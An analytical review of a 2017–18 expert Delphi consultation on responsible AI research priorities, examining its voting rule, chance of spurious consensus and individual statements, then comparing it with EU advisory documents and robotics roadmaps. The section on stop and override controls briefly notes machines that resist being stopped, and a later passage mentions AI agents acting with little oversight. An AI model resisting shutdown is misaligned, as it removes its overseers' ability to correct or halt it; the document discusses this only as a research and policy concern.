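In the interim report, Taylor and colleagues had suggested a different method, using the mean and standard deviation of the votes, which would have distinguished strong agreement from weak. They don't explain the change or say whether they made it before seeing the votes. Under the simpler rule they used, a reluctant "agree" counts the same as an enthusiastic one. For example, one expert who voted for research on how the law can ensure responsible behaviour commented that they agreed "only mildly", because they thought the law was a weak and inefficient way to do so.

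Of the 33 assertions, 22 passed in the second round. The organisers used the panel's comments to rewrite the other 11 as 18 new ones. Eight experts voted on these in the third round, and 11 of the new assertions passed. This brought the number accepted to 33, which matches the original number only by coincidence. NGI's *Responsible Autonomous Machines* (2018) reports this total. The programme put it online that April, and the final report followed in June.

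Under the rule, the panel could also reach consensus against a statement. It did so once, voting 6–1 against concentrating AI research on tasks where machines can outperform people. Taylor and colleagues include the rejected statement among their 33 "research priorities", so the panel approved only 32.

### The statements that failed

Seven of the 18 rewritten assertions failed in the third round. The final report doesn't list them, but the numbering suggests that two of them were 20.1 and 23.1. The organisers numbered the original assertions from 0 to 32 and gave the rewritten ones decimals, so 20.2 is the second version of number 20. The published list contains 20.2 and 23.2 but not 20.1 or 23.1. Number 20 was about the economic motives behind technical systems, and number 23 was about how machines' decisions differ from those people make in the same situation.

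Two of the original assertions do not appear on the list, even in revised form. One was that AI systems cannot set their own goals. The other was a proposal to set up a European committee on the social ethics of AI and robotics before funding technical research. The expert who proposed it argued that the real issues were political, including who benefits and who loses their job, and that spending research money on them would reduce them to technicalities. This challenged the consultation's assumption that research was the right response. It would be useful to know how many panel members agreed.

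The omission is a pity, because Taylor and colleagues had written in the interim report that disagreement would be "a valid result in itself" and could show where more research was needed. They also didn't publish the second-round votes on the 11 assertions that failed, so readers can't tell whether an assertion failed narrowly or split the panel evenly.

### How the statement on autonomy changed

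Assertion 3 shows how rewriting could change an expert's comment. In the first round, one expert complained that philosophers and engineers use "autonomy" in different senses, which makes it hard to decide which machines count as autonomous. The researchers turned this into an assertion that philosophers, ethicists and engineers should debate the concept until they agree on it, to establish which types of machine "qualify for ethical concern".

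This failed in the second round. It had combined a request for a shared definition with the idea that the definition would show which machines raise ethical questions. The organisers split it in two:

- *Assertion 3.1:* people need a common understanding of autonomy, or of autonomous capabilities.
- *Assertion 3.2:* every machine qualifies for ethical concern, whether or not it uses AI, because any machine can cause harm.

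Both passed 6–2, but the second undermines the reason for the first. If every machine qualifies for ethical concern, nobody needs to define autonomy to find out which ones do. One expert who voted against 3.1 made nearly this point: "A machine does not need autonomy to have ethical impact".

The comments also show that the six votes for 3.1 didn't all mean the same thing. One supporter wanted a shared understanding of particular capabilities but thought one of autonomy itself was neither necessary nor possible. Another expert, who also doubted that a shared understanding of autonomy was possible, voted against. An opponent of 3.2 objected that a meteorite can cause harm too, and nobody considers that an ethical matter. A supporter wanted to go further, because even a machine that does only good may distribute that good unfairly.

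If one supporter had voted the other way, the result would have been 5–3 and the assertion would have failed. So the evidence that the panel agreed about autonomy is weak.

### Could the votes be due to chance?

A rule that accepts 7–3 is easy to satisfy. Suppose that ten experts had decided each vote by tossing a coin. Of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes, 120 have exactly seven votes in favour, 45 have eight, ten have nine and one has all ten. The same numbers apply to votes against. The probability that a meaningless statement would reach consensus in one direction or the other is therefore

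2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 34%.

With eight voters, the probability is 2 × (28 + 8 + 1) / 256, or about 29%. It also varies erratically when someone doesn't vote. It is 18% with nine voters and 45% with seven, where a 5–2 vote is enough.

Knowing only the rule, we would learn very little from the statement that "the panel reached consensus". The actual votes are much better evidence. The table shows the 19 assertions that passed in the second round with all ten experts voting, next to the probability of each result if the experts had voted by coin toss.

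| Vote | Assertions | Probability by coin toss, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 9–1 | 6 | 2.0% |
| 8–2 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 7–3 | 0 | 23.4% |

If the panelists had voted by coin toss, three or four of the 33 assertions would be expected to have results of 8–2 or stronger, but 19 did. The most common passing result by far would have been 7–3, but no assertion passed that way. The other three assertions that passed in this round had nine votes each, two at 8–1 and one at 7–2. In the third round, four assertions passed unanimously and five passed with one vote against the majority. Only the two on autonomy were more closely split, at 6–2.

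A realistic concern is that experts agree to almost any reasonable-sounding request for research. If each of ten experts had an 80% chance of agreeing with any statement, whatever it said, about 88% of statements would pass. Only two-thirds passed in the second round, so the panel was more selective than that.

The interim report contains better evidence that the votes were related to the assertions' content. It records how many experts made each assertion in the first round, before they had seen each other's answers. Two or more experts had made 14 of the 33 assertions, and all 14 passed in the second round. Each of the 11 that failed had come from only one expert. If passing were unrelated to the number of experts behind an assertion, the probability of all 14 passing would be about 1 in 2,500. Part of the explanation is that people vote for their own ideas, and that an assertion merged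 from several answers tends to be vaguer and easier to accept. But an idea that several people propose independently is also more likely to have wide support, and the votes are consistent with that.

### A small and shrinking panel

The organisers had good reasons to keep the panel small: the experts were busy, the questions needed long written answers, and two people had to read all of them in full. But by the third round only eight experts remained, fewer than the minimum of ten the organisers had thought necessary to cover the subjects.

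Drop-out matters most if the people who leave are the ones who disagree. The final report doesn't say who left or why. A very pessimistic assumption is that the two experts who left after the first round would have voted against the majority on every assertion in the second. In that case, 13 of the 22 would still have passed, including every one with no more than one vote on the losing side. The 8–2 results would all have failed, because they would have become 8–4, which is exactly two to one. Under the same assumption about the two who left before the third round, six of the 11 would still have passed.

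A larger problem, which no calculation can fix, is that the 12 panelists weren't a representative sample. They were the 14% of the 88 people invited who had the time and interest to write detailed answers. A different 12 might have produced a different list in the first round, especially since 19 of the 33 assertions depended on one person's answer. The votes can show that this panel agreed with a statement, but not that experts in general would or that the panel thought of everything important.

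### What is known about Delphi studies in general

Researchers have argued about the Delphi method for decades. Harold Sackman, one of its strongest critics, worked at RAND, where the method began. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he complained of vague questions, careless selection of experts and pressure to agree. He recommended that people stop using the conventional method until experiments had shown it to be scientifically sound.

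Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the experiments done by then and reported more favourable findings. Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of people's separate judgements in 12 studies, worse in two, and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and equally well in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of consulting a group, and many of the experiments used students instead of experts.

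This is moderately encouraging for anyone who wants a forecast. But it is little help in judging the Southampton study, because such experiments measure accuracy, and nobody can check a research agenda for accuracy.

Sackman's complaint about vague questions applies fairly strongly to the Southampton study, but his complaint about pressure to agree applies less. In a classic Delphi study, experts answer the same question several times, but the Southampton panel never voted twice on the same wording. In the third round, the panel did not vote again on the 22 assertions that had passed in the second, and it voted only once on each of the 18 new ones. This reduced the pressure to conform, but it also removed much of Delphi's intended benefit, since no expert could change their vote on an assertion after reading a colleague's objection to it.

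In *Defining Consensus*, Diamond and colleagues (2014) examined how 100 Delphi studies handled consensus. Ninety-eight of the studies reported assessing consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was a percentage of agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. The Southampton organisers did state their rule, which sets a lower threshold of just over 67%. The choice makes little difference here, because all 33 results also meet a 75% threshold and 30 meet one of 80%. Only 15 meet a 90% threshold.

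The summary at the front of the final report doesn't allow these comparisons, because it turns the assertions into recommendations and leaves out the votes. Taylor, Pickering and colleagues (2019) repeated those recommendations in *D2.3 NGI Guide V3*, a later roadmap for the Commission. In the body of the final report, Taylor and colleagues give the votes and, within each theme, list the assertions with the strongest agreement first. This order reflects agreement rather than priority, because the experts never had to choose between assertions or divide a budget among them. A 10–0 vote could mean that all ten thought a piece of research only mildly useful.

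## What research did the 2017–18 panel say is needed?

The panel approved 32 statements, but only 13 call for something to be researched, investigated or understood. The rest are instructions for building and governing AI, or general claims about it, so a funder has to work out what research they imply. The experts' first-round answers help with this because they are more specific, and the interim report, HUB4NGI's *NGI Guide* (2017), reproduces many of them.

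The table shortens all 33 statements, with votes for and against. Italics mark the 13 that ask for research outright.

| Theme | No. | Statement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | Take ethical implications and norms into account in AI research and technical choices | 10–0 |
| | 1 | *Investigate ethical dilemmas in applications of AI, including trade-offs* | 9–1 |
| | 2 | Ethical and practical considerations in design depend on each other | 8–1 |
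| | 3.1 | Reach a common understanding of "autonomy" | 6–2 |
| | 3.2 | All machines qualify for ethical concern, because all can cause harm | 6–2 |
| Transparency | 4 | Make AI decisions transparent, and explain and justify them | 9–1 |
| | 5 | Make AI decisions understandable to lay people | 8–2 |
| | 6 | Be transparent about where data come from, as well as about decisions | 8–2 |
| | 7 | Transparency requires a record of reliability and comprehensible past behaviour | 8–2 |
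| Regulation and control | 12 | Certify reliably safe AI, and define criteria for safety | 10–0 |
| | 14.1 | Agree on achievable remedies for malfunctions | 8–0 |
| | 10 | Provide ways to monitor and constrain AI, including stop or override controls | 9–1 |
| | 13.1 | *Identify what determines who or what is liable in different cases* | 7–1 |
| | 9 | *Find out how law can ensure responsible behaviour* | 8–2 |
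| | 11 | *Find out whether and how people can reverse AI decisions* | 8–2 |
| Socioeconomic impact | 15 | *Study effects on workers, including lost jobs, lost skills and psychological harm* | 10–0 |
| | 20.2 | *Study AI's economic impact and how AI differs from other mechanisation* | 7–0 |
| | 17 | *Understand public attitudes to AI, especially trust* | 9–1 |
| | 19 | *Find out how users can identify and guard against discrimination by AI* | 9–1 |
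| | 24.1 | Assess who benefits from each AI application and who may suffer | 6–1 |
| | 23.2 | Concentrate AI research on applications where AI can outperform people | 1–6 |
| | 18 | *Study how AI fits into networks of people and machines* | 8–1 |
| | 16 | *Study the threats that future AI may pose to humankind* | 8–2 |
| | 22 | *Find out how to test AI against values such as freedom and privacy* | 7–2 |
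| Design | 25 | Embed ethical principles in AI development | 10–0 |
| | 27 | Use inclusive, interdisciplinary teams | 10–0 |
| | 29.2 | Make AI sensitive to non-human entities where necessary, as in farming | 8–0 |
| | 26 | Make engineers aware of possible bias in training data | 9–1 |
| | 29.1 | Consider in design how AI advances human interests and values | 7–1 |
| | 28.1 | Prefer adequate, publicly debated definitions to formal ones | 6–1 |
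| Responsibility | 32.1 | *Work out when moral responsibility should become legal liability* | 8–0 |
| | 30 | People, not AI systems, bear responsibility, and developers are responsible for their tools | 8–2 |
| | 31 | *Study "AI responsibility" in multidisciplinary teams* | 8–2 |

### Ethical dilemmas and the objection to trade-offs

The statement on ethical dilemmas came from three experts. One wanted to know which features of a situation matter ethically, which duties follow from them, and how a machine should weigh duties that conflict. Another pointed out that people disagree about values and asked for research on how to reconcile their judgements.

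The organisers summarised this as the study of dilemmas and trade-offs. The only expert who voted against it disliked the idea of trade-offs in ethical reasoning and wanted to put human rights first. One of the nine supporters had a similar worry, and thought researchers should not concentrate on "solving" dilemmas and should think more about the values a system learns.

The difference would affect what researchers do. Suppose the cameras on a self-driving car record everyone it passes. A researcher who accepts trade-offs would try to find out how much privacy people would give up for fewer accidents. A researcher who starts from rights would first ask which uses of the footage are unacceptable, however many accidents they prevent. A funder could cite the 9–1 vote in support of either project.

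The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) supports the dissenter. The group, which advises the European Commission, criticised debates about self-driving cars for focusing on trolley problems, thought experiments in which every choice results in death. It argued that these problems encourage people to treat ethics as calculation and to neglect the earlier design decisions that led to the dilemma.

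Two of the unanimous statements, numbers 0 and 25, both call for ethics in AI research and development. Several panellists added that designers can follow ethical principles without programming them into the machine. But one expert explained in the first round that designers can't leave values until the end, because training a system usually means choosing a function for it to optimise, and this choice already settles part of what matters. For example, if a lending program's function counts only unpaid loans, it doesn't penalise wrongly refusing a reliable applicant. A module added later to veto unethical decisions would be correcting a program trained without regard for those applicants.

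### Explanations and trust

The panel voted 8–2 for making AI decisions understandable to lay people. In the most useful first-round answer, a panelist noted that cognitive scientists know a good deal about what makes an explanation helpful, but that nobody had turned this knowledge into recommendations for AI developers. Researchers could therefore start by testing explanations on the people who will receive them. For example, a rejected loan applicant can do little with a list of a thousand numerical weights, but can use the fact that a smaller debt would have changed the result.

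The panellists differed on what explanations are for. One supporter wanted them only because they increase trust, and wrote that understandable AI "is not intrinsically better". One opponent didn't think people need to understand the decisions, but wanted developers to explain them as far as feasible and let others check and revise them. These aims require different experiments, because an explanation that persuades people to accept a wrong decision succeeds at building trust but fails at helping them check the decision. Checking seems the better aim, since trust in a system is only useful when the system is trustworthy.

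The same problem affects statement 7, that transparency requires both a record of reliability and comprehensible past behaviour. The expert who proposed it wanted machines to make acceptable ethical decisions in a range of tests, but thought genuine consent also requires some understanding of how the machine reaches its decisions. An opponent replied that both features matter for trust rather than transparency, and that trust doesn't require both. This seems right, since most airline passengers trust an autopilot without understanding it. Taylor and colleagues list transparency, reliability, comprehensibility and information about training data as sources of trustworthiness, but the panel did not examine which matters most.

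Trust may also come from how machines are governed. Alan Winfield, a roboticist on the panel, and his colleague Jirotka soon argued that public trust depends on ethical governance, which includes standards, regulation and public engagement (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018). On this view, people may trust a machine because they trust whoever supervises it.

The panel voted 9–1 for research on public attitudes. A supporter recommended asking about particular applications, because AI in general is too broad. In the 2017 Eurobarometer survey that Taylor and colleagues cite, 61% of respondents had a positive view of robots and AI, and 88% agreed that these technologies need careful management. These general answers would not help a company predict whether people will ride in its self-driving cars.

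### Certification, remedies and stop controls

All ten experts agreed that AI needs safety certification, but their comments show that much research would have to come first. One pointed out that certification matters for self-driving cars but not for a program that plays the board game Go. Someone therefore has to decide which applications are safety-critical. Another thought general safety criteria would be "incredibly hard" to write and preferred to approve a system for a few uses, then slowly add more. A third wanted a new discipline of safety-critical AI, built on existing safety and software engineering.

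The gradual approach is attractive, but it raises its own research problem. A regulator that first approves a car for dry motorways must later decide how much the car's record there counts as evidence that it would be safe in towns. Pedestrians are rare on motorways, so even a million trouble-free miles might be weak evidence.

The 8–0 statement on remedies began as a proposal to identify penalties for whoever is liable when a machine does harm. The experts considered this too narrow, because people can also undo or limit harm. Researchers would have to find out how each kind of system fails, what harm follows, and whether existing procedures are adequate. One panellist expected remedies to exist already in many cases. Taylor and colleagues give the example of emergency procedures after a car crash, most of which apply whether or not a person was driving. One expert saw a bigger obstacle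 in the secrecy of large social media companies. Users can't seek redress for a malfunction if only the company can detect it.

The panel backed stop and override controls 9–1, on the grounds that a machine that learns to achieve an objective may pursue it in ways its designers did not expect, and people should then be able to intervene, if only by shutting it down. The one opponent also usually wanted a person in charge, but thought that human intervention would occasionally make things worse. For example, a driver who grabs the wheel while the car is swerving around a child may cause the accident it was about to avoid. Researchers therefore need to work out when an override is safe to use, as well as how to build one.

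Taylor and colleagues recommend that stop controls "must fail safe", meaning that a fault in the control should leave the machine in a harmless state. This is hard because stopping, which usually makes a factory robot harmless, is dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. The panel's statement doesn't address machines that resist being stopped, a problem the 2015 agenda had already raised.

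One expert proposed research on reversing AI decisions, similar to the way a personal computer can be restored to an earlier state. The proposal passed 8–2. One opponent thought that reversing an AI decision would differ little from reversing any other automated decision in the near future, and that research on reversing a superintelligent machine's decisions would be premature.

But even ordinary decisions can be hard to reverse. A bank can grant a mortgage that its program wrongly refused, but by then someone else may have bought the house. Taylor and colleagues note that, to repair its reputation, a company whose system discriminates will need to do more than reverse the decisions. Researchers could find out how long each kind of decision remains reversible, so that designers know which ones need a person's approval beforehand.

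### Workers, discrimination and who benefits

The unanimous statement on workers covers several different studies. The first-round answers mention jobs that self-driving cars and delivery drones might replace, the health effects of large-scale job loss, and doctors who lose skills because they depend on diagnostic machines or surgical robots. Labour economists could study which jobs are replaced, but studying doctors' loss of skills would need years of observation in hospitals. Two panellists also wanted research on benefits, such as new kinds of work, and one of them thought existing studies were biased towards problems.

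The panel voted 7–0 for research on how AI's economic effects differ from those of earlier machines. Taylor and colleagues illustrate one possible difference with a quote from a 2017 opinion by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body that includes employers' and workers' representatives. Citing the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, the EESC argued that older machines mainly replaced muscle power, while AI replaces cognitive skills and affects virtually all sectors at once. People who lose their jobs usually look for work in another sector, and they will have fewer places to go if AI reduces employment in most sectors together. Taylor and colleagues sensibly treat the claim as something for researchers to test.

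The panel voted 9–1 to approve a statement on how *users* of AI can protect themselves from discrimination. This wording leaves out many of the people the statement was meant to help. The expert who raised the subject was worried about disadvantaged groups and algorithms in criminal justice, but a defendant whom a court's program rates as likely to reoffend isn't a user of that program and may not know it exists. One supporter noticed this and thought it more important to help people who are affected by AI without using it.

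Statement 24.1, on who benefits and who may suffer, also lost some of its original meaning. It began as one expert's attack on the phrase "beneficial AI". The expert argued that all AI benefits someone, even if only the researchers who publish papers about it, and that AI that benefited all of humanity would benefit terrorists too. The expert then asked who gets to decide who benefits, and why anyone else should accept the decision. The final statement leaves out the question of who decides. It passed 6–1. One supporter wanted an ethical risk assessment for every AI system, while another said that repainting a robot's arm shouldn't require a new assessment.

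The panel reached consensus against only one statement, voting 6–1 to reject the view that research should concentrate on applications where AI is known to outperform people. One expert saw no reason to limit the field like this. Another pointed out that a simple care robot can help an old person stay at home even if a human carer would do the job better. A third thought research should concentrate on cases where AI might replace people, whether or not it does the work better. A fourth objected that developers already prefer easy problems and neglect hard ones.

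These are good reasons, but statement 23.2 was a poor substitute for the original proposal, which was to compare the decisions of machines and people in the same situation. We may excuse a driver who makes the wrong choice in the second before a collision, because the driver is under pressure. A machine isn't under that pressure, so perhaps we should hold it to a higher standard. Rejecting statement 23.2 did not answer that question, which matters to anyone setting a safety standard for self-driving cars.

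### Threats from future AI

The panel voted 8–2 for research on the threats that future AI may pose to humankind. One expert had argued in the first round that highly intelligent AI could in principle threaten human existence, and that even a small probability of this justified research.

Three of the four comments on the statement described the threat as remote or the research as premature. One supporter called the threat theoretical and wanted researchers to avoid alarming the public. Another found the questions interesting but too far off for major funding. An opponent believed that nobody yet knew enough about future AI to study it meaningfully. The advice to wait looks mistaken in 2026, when AI agents carry out long tasks with little human oversight and participants in international meetings call for research on keeping control of them. The fourth comment, also from an opponent, was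 that "humankind" was too general a term and that researchers should consider the particular people and other sentient creatures affected.

The statement also covered threats that were already near in 2017. Its sources mention workplace safety, the use of robots to kill people in war, and a mass failure of industrial machines or self-driving cars. An expert suggested making networks less centralised and less interconnected, so that one fault or attack could not stop every vehicle at once. Engineers could have started this work immediately, but it is not a separate item among the 33 statements.

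### Defining autonomy without formal definitions

The panel wanted a common understanding of autonomy (6–2), but also warned that formal definitions could hide important nuances, take too long and delay research (6–1). The warning came from reversing one expert's proposal, which asked for formal definitions of "beneficial", "responsibility" and "autonomy" because loose use of these words was contributing to public unease about AI.

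The two results are compatible if the common understanding can be informal, which the panel's request for "adequate" definitions may allow. An informal understanding might resemble another first-round answer, in which an expert wrote that AI systems are autonomous only in their plans and can't set their own goals, let alone their motives. A self-driving car, for example, chooses a route but not the destination. Engineers and philosophers could use this distinction without agreeing on a full theory of autonomy.

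The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies calls "autonomy" "somewhat of a misnomer" when applied to machines. The group argues that in ethics, autonomy means the ability to set one's own standards and choose one's own purposes, which only people have. No machine is autonomous by this definition, so it can't help a regulator decide which machines need supervision.

Regulators do need some definitions to be exact. The panel unanimously wanted criteria for safety, and a manufacturer can't show it has met a criterion that each inspector interprets differently. Perhaps the best reading of the two votes is that researchers should define precisely what they plan to test and leave broad terms such as "autonomy" open to debate. A supporter of the warning said roughly this, accepting that machine-learning methods need formal definitions. The one opponent thought the real problem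 was the lack of a general theory of intelligence comparable to those in physics.

Some other statements on design are less specific. The panel voted 10–0 for inclusive, interdisciplinary teams, and one member wanted an option above "strongly agree". It also voted 7–1 that designers should consider how AI advances human interests and values. One supporter asked which humans, and the opponent said that some human values are not admirable. The expert behind this statement had originally asked how to involve users in design, a more practical research question that the organisers left out when they rewrote the statement.

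### Responsibility when nobody is at fault

The unanimous call for research on when moral responsibility should become legal liability depends on distinguishing senses of responsibility that everyday speech often blurs. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies separates several, including causing a result, having to account for it, having to pay for the damage, and deserving blame.

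The law can require people to pay for harm even when they don't deserve blame. Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, even producers who had not been careless had to compensate people harmed by their defective products. Conversely, a programmer who ignored a colleague's warning may deserve blame for a crash that only the employer has to pay for. Researchers would have to decide which of these arrangements suit AI, and one panellist called this a very difficult question for lawyers and philosophers. Another supported the research but doubted that it would lead to any agreement.

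The panel also voted 7–1 that research should identify the factors that determine liability in different cases. Courts already divide liability between users, repairers and manufacturers, and one supporter thought this practice might provide the answer. Another wanted researchers to consider whether anyone would be liable at all.

Most panellists agreed that people, not AI systems, bear responsibility, but they disagreed, mainly about which people. One supporter thought developers were responsible for the quality of their tools, but not for how others used them. An opponent pointed out that AI systems may interact in ways that no designer could have predicted, and that society should prepare for problems "without any one individual being at fault". For example, two self-driving cars from different companies might each give way to the other and block an ambulance. Both may have followed sensible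 rules, and neither company could easily have tested its car against the other's.

Catelijne Muller, who wrote the EESC's 2017 opinion, took a firmer view, dismissing criminal liability for machines as absurd because "there will always be a natural person to pursue", according to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. Her reasoning is plausible for compensation, since the law can make an owner or manufacturer pay without finding anyone guilty, but less plausible for blame. The European Group on Ethics asked whether people might become "moral 'crumple zones'", placed in a system merely to absorb liability, and always pursuing a person could have that effect.

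European policy had not settled these questions either. In April 2018 the Commission promised guidance on how the 1985 directive applied to new technologies, Agence Europe reported in *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, complained in *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018) that the Commission had made no clear commitment to update the rules.

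Five of the 12 experts had contributed to the statement on studying "AI responsibility" in multidisciplinary teams. One asked who is responsible when unconnected programmers in different countries write the parts of an open-source algorithm. Another asked how people and machines working as a team should share responsibility. A supporter accepted the research only if it aimed to divide responsibility among human designers. British researchers later pursued this subject in four projects across computer science, robotics, philosophy, law and the social sciences. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI* (2023) brought these projects together.

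### Does the context matter more than the algorithm?

Taylor and colleagues conclude that most aspects of responsible AI depend more on the context in which people use AI than on the underlying algorithm. Two applications may use the same algorithm but create different risks, affect different people and fall under different laws. For example, mistakes matter much more in an image-recognition program that looks for tumours than in a similar one that sorts holiday photographs. On this view, AI is a tool, and ethics and regulation should deal with its use.

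Considering AI one context at a time lets regulators build on existing rules for cars or medicines, and lets researchers study a definite situation instead of AI in general. Panellists wanted systems approved for one context at a time, liability examined case by case and the public asked about particular applications.

But the panel never voted on the general claim. The organisers inferred it from the comments. Before the consultation, they had described the matter as a debate between people who wanted to design ethics into AI and people who wanted to govern its applications. Some of the panel's statements also fit the first view. Bias in training data enters a system before anyone uses it. One expert wrote that several AI techniques inherently lack transparency, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. This lack of transparency is a property of the algorithm, although its consequences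 are more serious in a hospital than in a game.

The claim is still partly true of general-purpose AI, such as large language models. Using one to write birthday greetings is less risky than using it to recommend doses of medicine, and a hospital needs to assess the second use however well the developer has tested the model. But three parts of the argument are weaker for general-purpose AI.

- **Designers can't foresee every context.** Taylor and colleagues recommend that they understand the expected uses and design for them. The developer of a language model can list some uses, but its customers will find others after release.
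- Thousands of applications may depend on one model. If it tends to invent facts, that fault can appear in a school, a law firm and a hospital at the same time. Each could look for it separately, but only the developer can correct the model itself.
- An AI agent partly creates its own context. If a user asks it to organise a conference, it may decide to read private emails or make payments, and the user may not know this in advance. An assessment of "organising conferences" would miss these risks unless it also covered what the agent is able to do.

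So the claim needs amending for general-purpose AI. Researchers have to study both the model's abilities and faults, which carry over to every application, and the particular uses that make those abilities and faults dangerous. The need to separate the two was less clear in the panel's example, the self-driving car, because the same company could plan the software and its use together.

### Three European documents

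Taylor and colleagues compared the panel's results with the EESC's 2017 opinion, the statement by the European Group on Ethics and the Commission's April 2018 plan. They found broad agreement on the main themes and differences on specific points. Nobody whom Taylor and colleagues name as a co-author or contributor belonged to the ethics group, so shared membership does not explain the agreement between the panel and the group. But the two were not entirely independent, because both drew attention to the Asilomar principles.

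The comparison table understates the overlap. It leaves privacy and inequality blank for the ethics group, although the group's statement has a principle on each. This makes little difference, because it is easy to agree that privacy or transparency is important, and the specific points are more informative.

The clearest difference is over **certification**. Taylor and colleagues note that the three documents called for testing and safety requirements but did not recommend certification. The ethics group wanted strict tests before release and mentioned certification only among its open questions. EESC (2017) asked for standard procedures to verify, validate and control AI systems. Two years later, EESC moved closer to the panel when its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence (Communication)* called for a "robust certification system" based on test procedures.

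The EESC was more definite than the panel about the legal status of machines. It opposed legal personality for robots and AI because makers who no longer bore the cost of accidents would have less reason to prevent them. The panel approved research on "who or what" is liable, which leaves open the possibility that a machine could be, even though most members thought that people bear responsibility.

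The advisory bodies also had a broader idea of human control than the panel, whose statement concerned mechanisms for monitoring and stopping a system. In EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller explained that people should also control "if, when and how" they use AI, and the ethics group likewise wanted people to choose whether to delegate a decision. Being able to stop a system does not give that choice to someone whose employer or government has already adopted it.

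The ethics group discussed autonomous weapons at some length, but none of the panel's 33 statements mentions them. The group also wanted democratic debate to settle the main decisions about regulating AI. The closest proposal to this in the consultation was the European committee on social ethics, which was eliminated in the voting.

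## What research do robotics specialists ask for?

Hardly any of the Southampton panel's 33 statements depend on the machine having a body, even though the panel's standard example was a self-driving car. Robotics specialists add problems that arise because a robot moves among people, some of whom never chose to use it.

### What a body changes

*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) uses an international standard's definition of a robot, which is roughly a programmable machine that moves within its surroundings to perform tasks with some autonomy. This definition excludes chatbots and voice assistants but includes machines that use no AI, such as some factory robots and devices that help people eat.

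A robot can injure people. A pizza-delivery robot shares the pavement with children and people who have trouble walking, none of whom have agreed to any terms of use. Switching a robot off may not end the problem, since a robot that stops in a doorway still blocks it. Someone who needs a robot's help to eat loses that help when the service ends. People also tend to treat moving machines as if they had intentions, so a lonely person may become attached to a care robot that feels nothing.

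Several companies may also work on the same robot, with one designing it, another adapting it to a particular building, and a third repairing it. Software updates can change how a self-driving car drives, so the car that hits someone may behave differently from the version inspectors approved.

### The 2010 principles of robotics

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and the other for arts and humanities, invited experts to the New Forest to discuss the ethics of robotics. About 25 people attended, according to Winfield's *Can robots be Three Laws safe?* (2010). Most of the core group worked on robotics and AI, and the others came from fields including law, psychology and art history. The councils put the resulting principles online in 2011, and a journal published them in 2017 as Boden, Bryson and colleagues' *Principles of robotics*.

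The group started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves. Boden and colleagues reject these laws mainly because they address the wrong party: any real law should apply to the people who design, sell and use robots. In shortened form, their five rules are:

1. Nobody should design robots as weapons, except for national security.
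2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Nobody should use the illusion of emotions or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

The second rule rests on the view that robots are tools, so if a robot breaks the law, one or more people are always legally and morally responsible. For the fifth rule, Boden and colleagues suggest a register of robots like the one for cars. An injured person would then know whom to approach first, even if a court later divided the liability between the designer and an owner who had modified the robot.

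Like Muller's argument that there is always a person to pursue, the rule that only humans are responsible works better for liability than for blame. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, pointed out that under this rule, replacing a worker with a robot removes a responsible agent. If a robot takes over a nurse's night round in a care home, for example, a person has to take over the nurse's responsibility. Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, asked what the rule implies about where people should use robots. Researchers could study which jobs need a responsible person present.

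In April 2016 a British society for AI research held a workshop in Sheffield to re-examine the principles. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that participants voted on 14 proposed changes and comments and adopted nine by majority, although the paper's percentages account for only seven. They argued over whether a robot could ever be more than a tool, and agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending through "a thorough and inclusive process".

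The principles were influential even unamended. Russell and colleagues cited them in the 2015 agenda, and a British standard on the ethical design of robots incorporates them. Winfield, one of the 14 people who wrote the principles, later sat on the Southampton panel, which approved nearly the same claim about responsibility by 8–2. That vote therefore isn't independent support for the rule.

### The Dagstuhl seminar

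The fullest research agenda from robotics specialists came out of a five-day seminar in September 2023 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, lists 31 participants from robotics, computer science, engineering, philosophy, cognitive science and the study of how people interact with robots. Only two worked for companies. The roadmap doesn't cover legal aspects, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly represent research in rich Western countries.

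The organisers proposed four themes: trust, fairness, reliability and understandability. Participants gave talks, split into working groups and voted in several rounds to choose further values. The final list was dignity, autonomy, privacy, safety, trust, justice or fairness, accountability and sustainability. Fisher and colleagues don't publish the votes. Some members of the fairness working group doubted that fairness deserved its prominence, and the philosopher Helen Beebee argued that AI researchers use the word too broadly. For example, a robot that knocks everyone over behaves badly even though it treats them all equally.

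Participants also drafted the roadmap together. Araiza-Illan and colleagues write that responsible robotics is about human responsibility, the same position the 2010 workshop took. But they also list moral agency in robots among the questions that need more attention, so the matter was less settled than their definition suggests.

The roadmap names 12 urgent gaps, with the people who should fill them and a rough timescale.

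| Priority | Who should work on it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of progress in responsible robotics | Social scientists, standards committees | Short term |
| Methods for setting requirements for responsible robots | Interdisciplinary teams, software engineers | Short term |
| Teaching responsible robotics | Educators, researchers | Short term |
| Putting explainability, predictability and understandability into practice | Engineers, philosophers | Short term |
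| Reporting irresponsible incidents and practices | Legislators, regulators, the profession | Medium term |
| Responsible use of technology on systemic problems when resources are limited | Policy experts, regulators | Medium term |
| Planning with several values in uncertain, changing situations | Computer scientists | Medium term |
| Testbeds for ethical harms and harms from interaction | Researchers in human–robot interaction, psychology and ethics; users | Medium term |
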